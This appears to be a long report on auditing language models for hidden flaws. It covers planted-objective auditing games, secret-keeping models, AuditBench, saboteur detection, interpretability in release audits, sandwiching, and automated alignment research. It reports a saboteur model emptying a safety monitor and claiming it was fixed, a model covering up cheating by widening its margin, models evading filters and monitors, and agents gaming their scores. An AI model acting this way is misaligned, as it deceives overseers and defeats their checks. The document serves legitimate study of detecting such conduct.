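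The lens's output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers also had to choose how many words' directions could combine to describe one activation, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They report that their main qualitative results held when they varied the method.

A language model trained to take activations as input and describe them in sentences could express more than a list of words. But it would also be a reporter, and it could become a human simulator if people wrote its training descriptions. Researchers could test for this by comparing its descriptions with those of a model that sees only the prompt. If both were equally accurate, the activations would have added nothing.

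Interpretations would also be harder to test if Olah was right that models' concepts become alien once models surpass human ability. The Jacobian lens ranks words from the model's vocabulary for every activation, even one that represents something people have no word for. The top-ranked words for that activation could look as reasonable as those for a familiar concept.

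## Audits of models with planted flaws and of models before release

An auditing game tests whether an auditor can find a flaw nobody has told her about, which a correct label for one feature doesn't show. The organisers know which flaw they planted, so they can count how often auditors find it, and they can learn which tools help by giving auditors different ones. If they include some models without a planted flaw, they can also count false alarms.

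### A model with a hidden objective

Most later work builds on the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then trained it to conceal this objective. The objective produced dozens of odd behaviors, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, auditors had to identify the single objective behind these behaviors.

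Three of the four human teams that played the game found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. This result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The organisers couldn't narrow the range by repeating the game with the same people, because they already knew the answer.

Interpretability helped auditors in this game, but mostly by leading them to the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that successful tools in the company's earlier experiments worked by helping an auditor trace odd behaviour to the data that had taught it. This is useful to a developer, who has the data, but it would help less if the responsible data were extremely rare or if no particular data were responsible.

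### Replacing the human teams with agents

An AI agent can play the same game many times, because each run starts without any memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three such agents:

- The *investigator* chats with a model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. It won the hidden-objective game 13% of the time.
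- The *evaluation agent* builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.
- The *red-teaming agent* holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but only by producing a large number of suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

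The investigator tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose from 13% to 42%. Ten independent attempts at 13% each would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. If the researchers used ten or more investigators, either the investigators tended to fail together or the combining agent sometimes passed over the right answer.

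Anthropic had also used the hidden-objective game while developing the investigator, so the investigator's score may overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar model. The agents sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so they are imperfect substitutes for human auditors.

### Finding the motive without the training data

Anthropic returned to the game in 2026 to find out whether an auditor could read the motive from the model's activations alone. The new tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* $V$ turns an activation $h$ into a passage of text, and the *reconstructor* $R$ tries to recover the activation from the text:

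$$h \;\rightarrow\; V(h) \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h} = R(V(h))$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat{h}$ is close to $h$, so nobody has to label what an activation means. This removes the most obvious way for the verbalizer to become a human simulator.

An auditor with this tool but without the training data uncovered the motive only 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, the success rate was below 3%, even with other interpretability tools. This is the clearest evidence from the game that a model's internals can reveal something beyond its training data.

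A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. In one case the verbalizer wrongly described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone can catch such an error by checking the text, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. The two copies could also develop wording that means one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human reader. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center raised this objection to rewarding a reporter for answers that help a second AI. Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative during training. It looks for themes that recur across them and tries to corroborate each finding by other methods.

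### Models that keep a secret

A hidden objective is hard to describe exactly, so some researchers plant a single fact instead. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never says it, and denies that a correct guess is right. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so the model had to infer it from the hints it was learning to give.

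The researchers compared *black-box* methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, with *white-box* methods, which use its internals. One white-box method, the *logit lens*, is the Jacobian lens without the matrix $J_\ell$, so it treats a middle layer's activation as if it were the last layer's. The method averages each word's score over the model's response and discards any word the model wrote. The other white-box method takes the most active features of a sparse autoencoder and matches them to words.

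| Method | Models whose word it found in ten attempts | Share of all attempts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Trick questions written by another model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Making the model complete "My secret word is", before play | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% | 16.5% |
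| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% | 35% |

White-box methods clearly beat direct and trick questions, but the best result came from reading the model's hints, as a player of the game would. Cywiński and colleagues give that result little weight because a model hiding a harmful objective is unlikely to give clues about it. They also chose layer 32 for the white-box methods after finding that the secret word often appeared there. An auditor who didn't know any of the words couldn't have chosen the layer this way.

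In a larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added two kinds of secret. One model follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding that makes text look like gibberish, and never reveals what the instruction says. Another answers questions as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret from one conversation and the output of the method being tested.

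To choose which sparse autoencoder features to show the auditor, the researchers scored each feature $f$ by

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is its average activation on the chosen words and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active on 1% of words scores 9.2. One with an average activation of 5 that is active on half of all words scores only 3.5, because it is probably too general to be informative.

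On ordinary questions, white-box information improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original model, which had no secret, did not help except with Base64, which the original model could already partly decode. So the improvement came from what the model with the secret had learned, rather than from the auditor reading meaning into any list of words.

When someone asked for the secret directly, the most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Having the model write the user's next message also worked well, perhaps because training had taught it to withhold the secret only in the assistant's replies. Both methods exceeded 90% for the Base64 and gender secrets. White-box methods helped less on direct questions, since a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret.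 For the Taboo models, asking for the word in another language helped, but almost nothing else did.

White-box methods looked far better on the Taboo models in an earlier draft of the study. Those models had been trained only on the secret-keeping task, which biased their activations towards the secret even in unrelated conversations. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. The way organisers plant a secret can therefore determine which method appears to work. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender there were only two options.

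### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to users from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of discreet answers alone or with those examples and a penalty for confessing. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and confession training, 56 in total.

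The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with the helper | 53.2% |
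| Writing the start of the model's reply, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then on discreet answers, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models also penalized for confessing. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, which was trained on conversations and penalized for confessing. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two points. Results for flaws planted one way therefore do little to predict results for flaws planted another way, and nobody knows which method produces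 flaws most like those that arise on their own.

Some audits failed because the agent didn't make good use of the evidence a tool produced, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. In one model that cheats on programming tasks by storing the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The "honest" alteration of activations made models confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. In another case, the sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though a black-box tool with a helper found it in 15.

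*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 study cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

The *AuditBench* success rates also don't measure false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and an agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. The original Llama model also had quirks of its own, so an agent could report a real flaw and still fail because it wasn't the planted one.

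### Telling saboteurs from sound models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used an auditing game to test a light version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three of five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and planted no flaw in the other two. To make the training data, they instructed a model to sabotage, recorded its responses, and deleted the instruction and the private reasoning. They also trained one saboteur on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically.

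Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with the models. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to judge blind which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each benign model less than 50%. In one of the incriminating conversations, a user asked a saboteur to fix a crashing safety monitor. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reported that the monitor was fixed.

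The auditing program alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage by the other two, but the program lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into an overall report and average scores. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores, so the result reflects his judgment at least as much as the quality of the tools.

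He also had to judge how much misbehaviour was too much. Both benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and one of them gave a clearly false report when acting as a monitor. He looked for more examples, found no clear ones, and kept his estimate of the chance that the model had a planted flaw below 50%. Two benign models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate, since even an auditor who wrongly accused half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time.

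Treutlein and colleagues emphasise that their saboteurs were overt and had not been trained to hide. Even so, the audit missed that one saboteur, when given the words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The researchers did not study saboteurs that underperform subtly, conceal their aims or behave well whenever they suspect a test, and leave these for later work.

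### Interpretability before release

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, contains a long section on the model's internals. The researchers studied these internals using sparse autoencoders, the verbalizer from the natural language autoencoder, and steering (adding a direction to the model's activations and observing how its behaviour changes).

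They began with a list of worrying concepts, such as deception and reward hacking, and identified a feature for each. During training, they flagged conversations in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Other Claude models sorted the flagged conversations into groups and removed the uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceitful characters. People then reviewed the most concerning groups. This threshold flags about 1% of conversations for each feature even if the model does nothing wrong, so the number of flags is little evidence of bad behavior until someone has read the conversations.

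One case in the card traces a finding from activations to a conclusion. An early version of the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task.

| What the model did | What the tools showed | Anthropic's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| While fixing another problem, wrote a search so broad that it returned the answer | No worrying features | A genuine accident |
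| Noticed that it had the answer | Features for cheating, privileged information and a "point of no return" | It recognised that its position was compromised |
| Wrote that it hadn't meant to see the answer | Features for rationalising theft and "just following orders" | It regarded the excuse as somewhat disingenuous |
| Submitted the answer, but widened its margin of error | Features for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation | It was covering up its cheating |

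The last interpretation doesn't depend much on the tools, because most readers would be suspicious of a model that wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The tools matter more in the first and third rows, where the evidence is weaker. An absence of worrying features shows that the search was accidental only if the researchers' features cover the ways a model might plan one. A feature for rationalising theft might respond to anything that sounds like an excuse, including a sincere one. The verbalizer's description of a "momentum toward self-justification" supported Anthropic's interpretation, but the company acknowledges that the verbalizer can invent details. Anthropic treats a concept as solid evidence when it appears consistently in the verbalizer's descriptions, especially at several points in the text.

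In another case, the tools seemed to disagree. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned a way around the block. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer described the model as considering its plan legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check and didn't show that the model thought doing so was wrong. This is plausible, but if the verbalizer had described guilt, the same features would have served as evidence of guilt.

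Steering experiments provide a stricter test. In one conversation, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords it had no permission to use. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" usually made the model stop and refuse to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model then used ordinary methods. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and a sense that it is bad. A person who knew only the feature's label would probably have predicted only one of these effects.

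### When a model suspects a test

Release audits rely heavily on artificial scenarios, so it matters whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The researchers used the verbalizer at the start of each reply to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in 7.6% of the replies in the automated audit of Mythos Preview, usually without any mention of the suspicion in the reply. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In ordinary programming work inside Anthropic, they found signs of suspicion in only seven of about 2,700 replies.

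The comparison shows that the verbalizer doesn't mention tests for every input. But the audit scenarios also look more like tests, and a description such as "constructed scenario" could simply reflect the text the model was reading. The verbalizer's results agreed only weakly with those of a probe trained to distinguish prompts that mention a test from prompts that don't. Anthropic is more confident in the cases that both methods flagged. It saw no obvious difference in behaviour on the scenarios that aroused the most suspicion.

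*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later card, argues that Anthropic underestimates this kind of awareness. It also points out that most of the AI evaluators come from the same family as the model, so they may agree because they share assumptions. It argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The point about shared assumptions also applies to the Mythos Preview audit, where Claude models sorted the flagged conversations and the verbalizer was a modified early version of Mythos Preview.

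### How the findings affected the assessment

Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring had revealed. In one training task, a bug had removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it did so. The solution was valid, but the researchers worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the verbalizer helped researchers find the training data that made an early version answer English questions in other languages. This finding is easier to trust than most because the researchers could look at the data.

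Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at hacking, and interpretability did not decide whether the model was released. Anthropic judged it the best-aligned model the company had trained, but warned that its rare misbehaviour could be very concerning. The company observed the cover-ups in early versions but not in the final one. In June, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the newer model still sometimes acts recklessly to complete a user's task, and that its internals indicate it is aware of overstepping when it does.

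Outside groups tested Mythos Preview's behaviour, but Anthropic's own researchers and models interpreted its internals. Anthropic, which built the model, also chose the concepts to monitor and wrote the conclusions.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a chance $p$ that a new model has a serious hidden flaw. Her audit finds such flaws with probability $h$ and raises a false alarm on a sound model with probability $f$. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a flaw becomes

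$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Take $p$ and $f$ as 10% each. An audit that finds 22% of flaws, the average on the hardest models in *AuditBench*, lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.8%. One that finds 58%, the rate of the best tool, lowers it to 4.9%, and one that finds 95% lowers it to 0.6%. (The *AuditBench* rates are generous here, since they allow ten guesses.)

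Auditors can learn $h$ and $f$ only from games, and only for flaws that someone thought to plant. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because brief training on a single behaviour changes a model in a small and recognisable way. A flaw that developed gradually through months of training might affect many parts of the model slightly. In a release audit, the auditor searches for the flaws that matter but has no list of them to check the results against, so nobody can tell whether a clean result means that the model is sound or that the search was poor.

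Both kinds of audit depend on the auditor's judgment, but games with planted flaws can measure how good it is. In the saboteur game, a person reading conversations found what the automated summary had left out, and in *AuditBench*, agents failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In release audits, judgments such as whether a feature for rationalising theft is evidence of a bad excuse go unscored unless steering or the training data happens to provide a check.

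A developer could measure more realistically how well auditors find flaws by occasionally including a model with planted flaws in its ordinary release audits without telling them. The auditors would then examine that model with the same tools, deadlines and expectation of finding nothing as any other release candidate. For flaws nobody planted, the developer can check the audit's findings only against what happens after release, which reveals only the failures that people notice.

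## Who decides that a method has worked

Someone has to decide whether the results of an audit or an experiment are good enough. Theorists decide by arguing about imagined cases, and experimenters usually compare a model's answers with ones they already know. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents do some of the research, which gave people many more results to judge.

### A game of builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center judges ideas for eliciting latent knowledge by playing a game. A *builder* proposes a training strategy, and a *breaker* tries to show how it could fail. Paul Christiano had described essentially the same method in *My research methodology* (2021), because he wanted a way to avoid serious misalignment that would work whatever neural networks turn out to learn. Christiano and colleagues describe a round as follows:

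1. The builder proposes a strategy, such as training a reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.
2. The breaker describes a case in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the people in it reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter she hopes training would produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

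If the builder's defence succeeds, the breaker has to find another case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The builder wins when nobody can think of a counterexample despite trying hard, and the strategy is then ready for experiments.

Most rounds stay informal. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes an "early game" of loose plans and objections that becomes more formal later. Christiano and colleagues compare their vagueness to a mathematician's when she leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalise it. Working informally lets them try many strategies on paper in the time one experiment would take.

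The game has no referee, so to win a round the breaker has to persuade the others that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer and knew that it was wrong. A case in which a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake would qualify, but one in which the thief replaces it atom by atom over many years would not, because people could disagree about whether that was theft. Christiano and colleagues would also reject a case about miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is people's only explanation, the researchers would like a model that understands viruses to answer that miasma was present, but people's idea of miasma is too vague for a different answer to count as an unambiguous failure.

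The researchers have no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. They look for signs, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the diamond and helps the model predict the footage. They don't expect to have a definition until someone solves the problem, and write that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They call this unsatisfying, but argue that it does little harm for now because existing approaches fail so clearly. In their view, the field will have made significant progress if people have to debate whether a model "really knew" something.

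That is a good defence of decisions to reject a proposal. People don't need a theory of knowledge to agree that a reporter failed when it reported that a stolen diamond was safe. But to accept a proposal, they have to judge that no counterexample exists, when the breakers may just have failed to think of one. The Alignment Research Center has had little practice making that judgment, since it found a counterexample to every family of winning ideas in the first round of its 2022 contest.

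### Sandwiching

Experimenters can avoid arguing about imagined cases if someone knows the right answers. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed working on models that could outperform the people training them at a particular task. Her example was GPT-3, which had been trained on a great deal of text about illness but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user.

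Ajeya Cotra wanted researchers to choose "fuzzy" tasks, for which no program can supply an adequate training signal. Giving health advice is one such task, because it has no clear result to train on, such as a win or a loss. Go doesn't qualify, because the result of each game is enough to train AlphaGo Zero, even though it probably makes moves that top players can't reliably recognise as good.

*Sandwiching* is an experiment on a model that is better at a task than one group of people, the non-experts, and worse than another, the experts. For health advice, the non-experts might be patients and the experts doctors. The non-experts train or question the model using the technique the researchers want to test, and try to get answers as good as the experts' own. The experts then grade the results. Researchers can also turn capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time or hiding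 some of the facts.

The experts must stay out of the training completely. A commenter on Cotra's post insisted on this, and Cotra agreed that she should have emphasised it more. If doctors supplied even some of the training data, the experiment would no longer show what patients could achieve without them.

Bowman and colleagues tried the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered academic multiple-choice questions, and questions about passages too long to read properly in the time they had. They could chat with an AI assistant that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone. This is encouraging, because they must have accepted many of its correct answers while rejecting some of its mistakes.

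The researchers could measure this improvement only because both tests came with answer keys. Sandwiching always needs experts who know the answers, or a record of the correct answers. It can show which techniques help non-experts supervise a model, and researchers can hope that the best technique also helps experts supervise a model that knows more than they do. But they can't run the experiment for that case, because nobody could grade the results.

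Choosing the experts can also mean choosing the standard by which a method is judged. Another commenter on Cotra's post imagined annotators who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support abortion rights. A method that turned the annotators' views into the experts' views would score well even if neither group had made a mistake. Sandwiching works best where both groups would accept the same correction, such as when someone has misread a passage.

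### Agents that do weak-to-strong research

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The agents were scored on the performance gap recovered (PGR). The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion. Jiaxin Wen, the first author, had also led the experiment on misled evaluators and the work on internal coherence maximization.

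Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat responses, where the task is to pick the better of two responses. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

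The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods, whereas the researchers were tuning old ones. The agents could also request a score on the test set as often as they liked, so the best result partly reflects selection on that test. But the difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

Some of their methods combined ideas already tried separately. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used a contrast-consistent search probe to find examples on which the strong model's activations supported the weak label. The method treated whichever side of the probe agreed more often with the weak labels as "true".

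Another method estimated how likely each weak label was to be right. Suppose the strong model gives response A a 30% chance of being better, the weak model picks A, and the method estimates that the weak model is right 70% of the time on questions like this. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better becomes

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3} = 0.5$$

If the weak model were right only half the time, its label would carry no information and the chance would stay at 30%. The method trained the strong model on these corrected probabilities, then used the trained model to re-estimate the probabilities. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.78.

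The researchers also tested whether the agents' methods worked elsewhere. They allowed some tuning but no changes to the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the scores:

| Method | Chat responses | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Their second best | 0.93 | 0.75 | Worse than the weak model |

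The second method relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

The next test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method tested there the agents' most effective one, but according to the study it was the label-correcting method above, which had a PGR of 0.78. Wen and colleagues found that Sonnet's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they didn't draw those preferences out well enough, and they tried only one method, so the agents' best idea may still work at that scale.

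The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted these, and new ones appeared after they tried to block them. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but catching them required someone to look at how the agents had obtained their scores.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Researchers used to have more good ideas than time to try them, but agents can now try hundreds. Researchers therefore need a score that still measures what they care about after hundreds of attempts to raise it. Human approval has the same problem when a model is trained to win it. Performance gap recovered (PGR) also requires correct labels, and a grader who shares the weak model's mistakes can make a successful student appear to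 have failed.

Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate aspects of research that have no simple score, such as how well someone has planned a project. People would first have to decide whether to trust a method that worked on chat, mathematics and coding to teach that skill.

### Ten alignment failures and their benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and help with harmful requests, and had the agents look for training methods that reduced each one. The models being trained were small open ones with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

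Three to five benchmarks measured each kind of misbehaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

They combined these with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ values together and takes the $n$th root. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the distance on three benchmarks gets 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero, however well it does on the others.

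The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the distance. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers then tested a leading method for each failure with Petri, the automated auditing program, and these methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas, and gave them up to eight hours each. The best agent methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures the people worked on. Chen's team doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

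Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". That is true of the scoring, but people made most of the decisions that determine what the score means.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which failures to study | The researchers |
| Which benchmarks measure them | The researchers, mostly from published ones |
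| Whether a benchmark is valid | The researchers, by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses |
| Whether a method follows the rules | Claude Opus 4.8, using rules the researchers wrote |
| Which method scores best | The benchmarks, some of which use a language model as the grader |
| How much loss of ability is acceptable | A threshold the researchers set |

Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers checked that its labels were right on the examples they read, that it differed from other benchmarks for the same failure, that it provoked the intended behaviour rather than confusion, and that it ran quickly enough. This is a sensible check for gross defects, but it can miss less frequent errors. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no wrong label about 28% of the time. Even when the sample does contain one, the reader may not recognise it as wrong.

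Choosing the unseen benchmarks took subtler judgment, because each had to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on. The researchers regard lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so a method that reduced only the first could still pass. This keeps the test fair to the method, but someone who reads "deception" in the results might think it covers both kinds of lying.

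The threshold for loss of ability also mattered. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly reduced performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. All ten winning methods passed, yet scores for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. The tests were too small to distinguish such drops from noise with the confidence the rule required. Chen and colleagues point out that passing can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

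In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is impressive for those failures, but Anthropic's full training also has to deal with failures the audit didn't cover.

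The study monitored 1,601 of the agents' attempts and found cheating in 39, none of which became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also acknowledge that when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, agents have no score to raise, so a person still has to notice the failure first.

### Whether judging research is easier than doing it

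Jan Leike, a co-author of the April study, has long argued that evaluation is easier than generation. One of his everyday examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) is that comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. He expects the same to be true of alignment research. If he is right, people could safely use research done by AI systems, even if they couldn't have done it themselves, provided they check it.

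The April study offers some support, since Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than proposing the ideas would have. But they had the PGR scores to help them, and they don't report how often they missed a mistake. They expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work easier to understand.

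John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that people can reliably judge alignment work they couldn't do. In the discussion of Cotra's post, he compared the problem to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants, and the owner can't tell what the contract leaves out. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a lawyer would get a much better contract. Businesses have had this problem for centuries without finding a good general solution.

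He gave an 80% probability that nobody could solve sandwiching in a way that works across subjects without a major conceptual advance. He also warned that projects judged only by human feedback would produce the most impressive demonstrations, since training would shape their outputs to look good to people. Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem, and that nobody knew whether it was easy or very hard. Another participant suggested that the owner might do as well as a lawyer if she could study the relevant law for a year. A year of study for each contract is impractical, but AI help might achieve something similar, which is the hope behind iterated amplification.

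Leike's examples are mostly about how much effort evaluation takes, and Wentworth's are about what a judge fails to notice. Both can be right about the same piece of research. In the 2024 experiment on misled evaluators, the reward model was never given the stories that its questions were about. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this in the code a year later. Finding it probably took much less work than running the experiment, as Leike would predict, but a reader who judged the paper by its text and results had no reason to suspect it.

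How well people can judge whether a method has worked depends largely on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates empirical research, in which experiments provide feedback, from conceptual research, in which people have to rely much more on judging arguments. He is more optimistic about evaluating empirical research, and hopes that progress there would make it easier to automate conceptual research safely.

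The automated studies fit this distinction well. It is an empirical question whether a training method raises PGR, and agents can answer it hundreds of times. It is also an empirical question whether a small language model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a person, though nobody has measured this properly. But it is largely a conceptual question whether success with today's models is a good reason to trust the method with a system that understands more than any person, and achieving a higher PGR wouldn't resolve it.

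Researchers could test part of the dispute by planting errors in alignment proposals and counting how many of those errors experts find, much as they do in auditing games. This would show how well experts catch known kinds of error. False alarms would be harder to measure, because researchers would have only other experts' opinion that a conceptual proposal without a planted error was sound.

### Turning test results into a release decision

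Developers have to act before researchers settle such disputes. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The tests could measure how often the model exceeded its permissions, but people had to decide what rate was acceptable. A model that exceeds its permissions in one of every 1,000 test tasks will do so about 1,000 times a day if users give it a million similar tasks daily. That might be tolerable if it usually reads a file it didn't need, but not if it sometimes attacks another company's computers.

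OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, despite finding that it could sometimes evade monitors when told to. The company went ahead after one set of worrying results and stopped after another. Both times, its staff had to judge how much the tests showed about what the model would do once people were using it.
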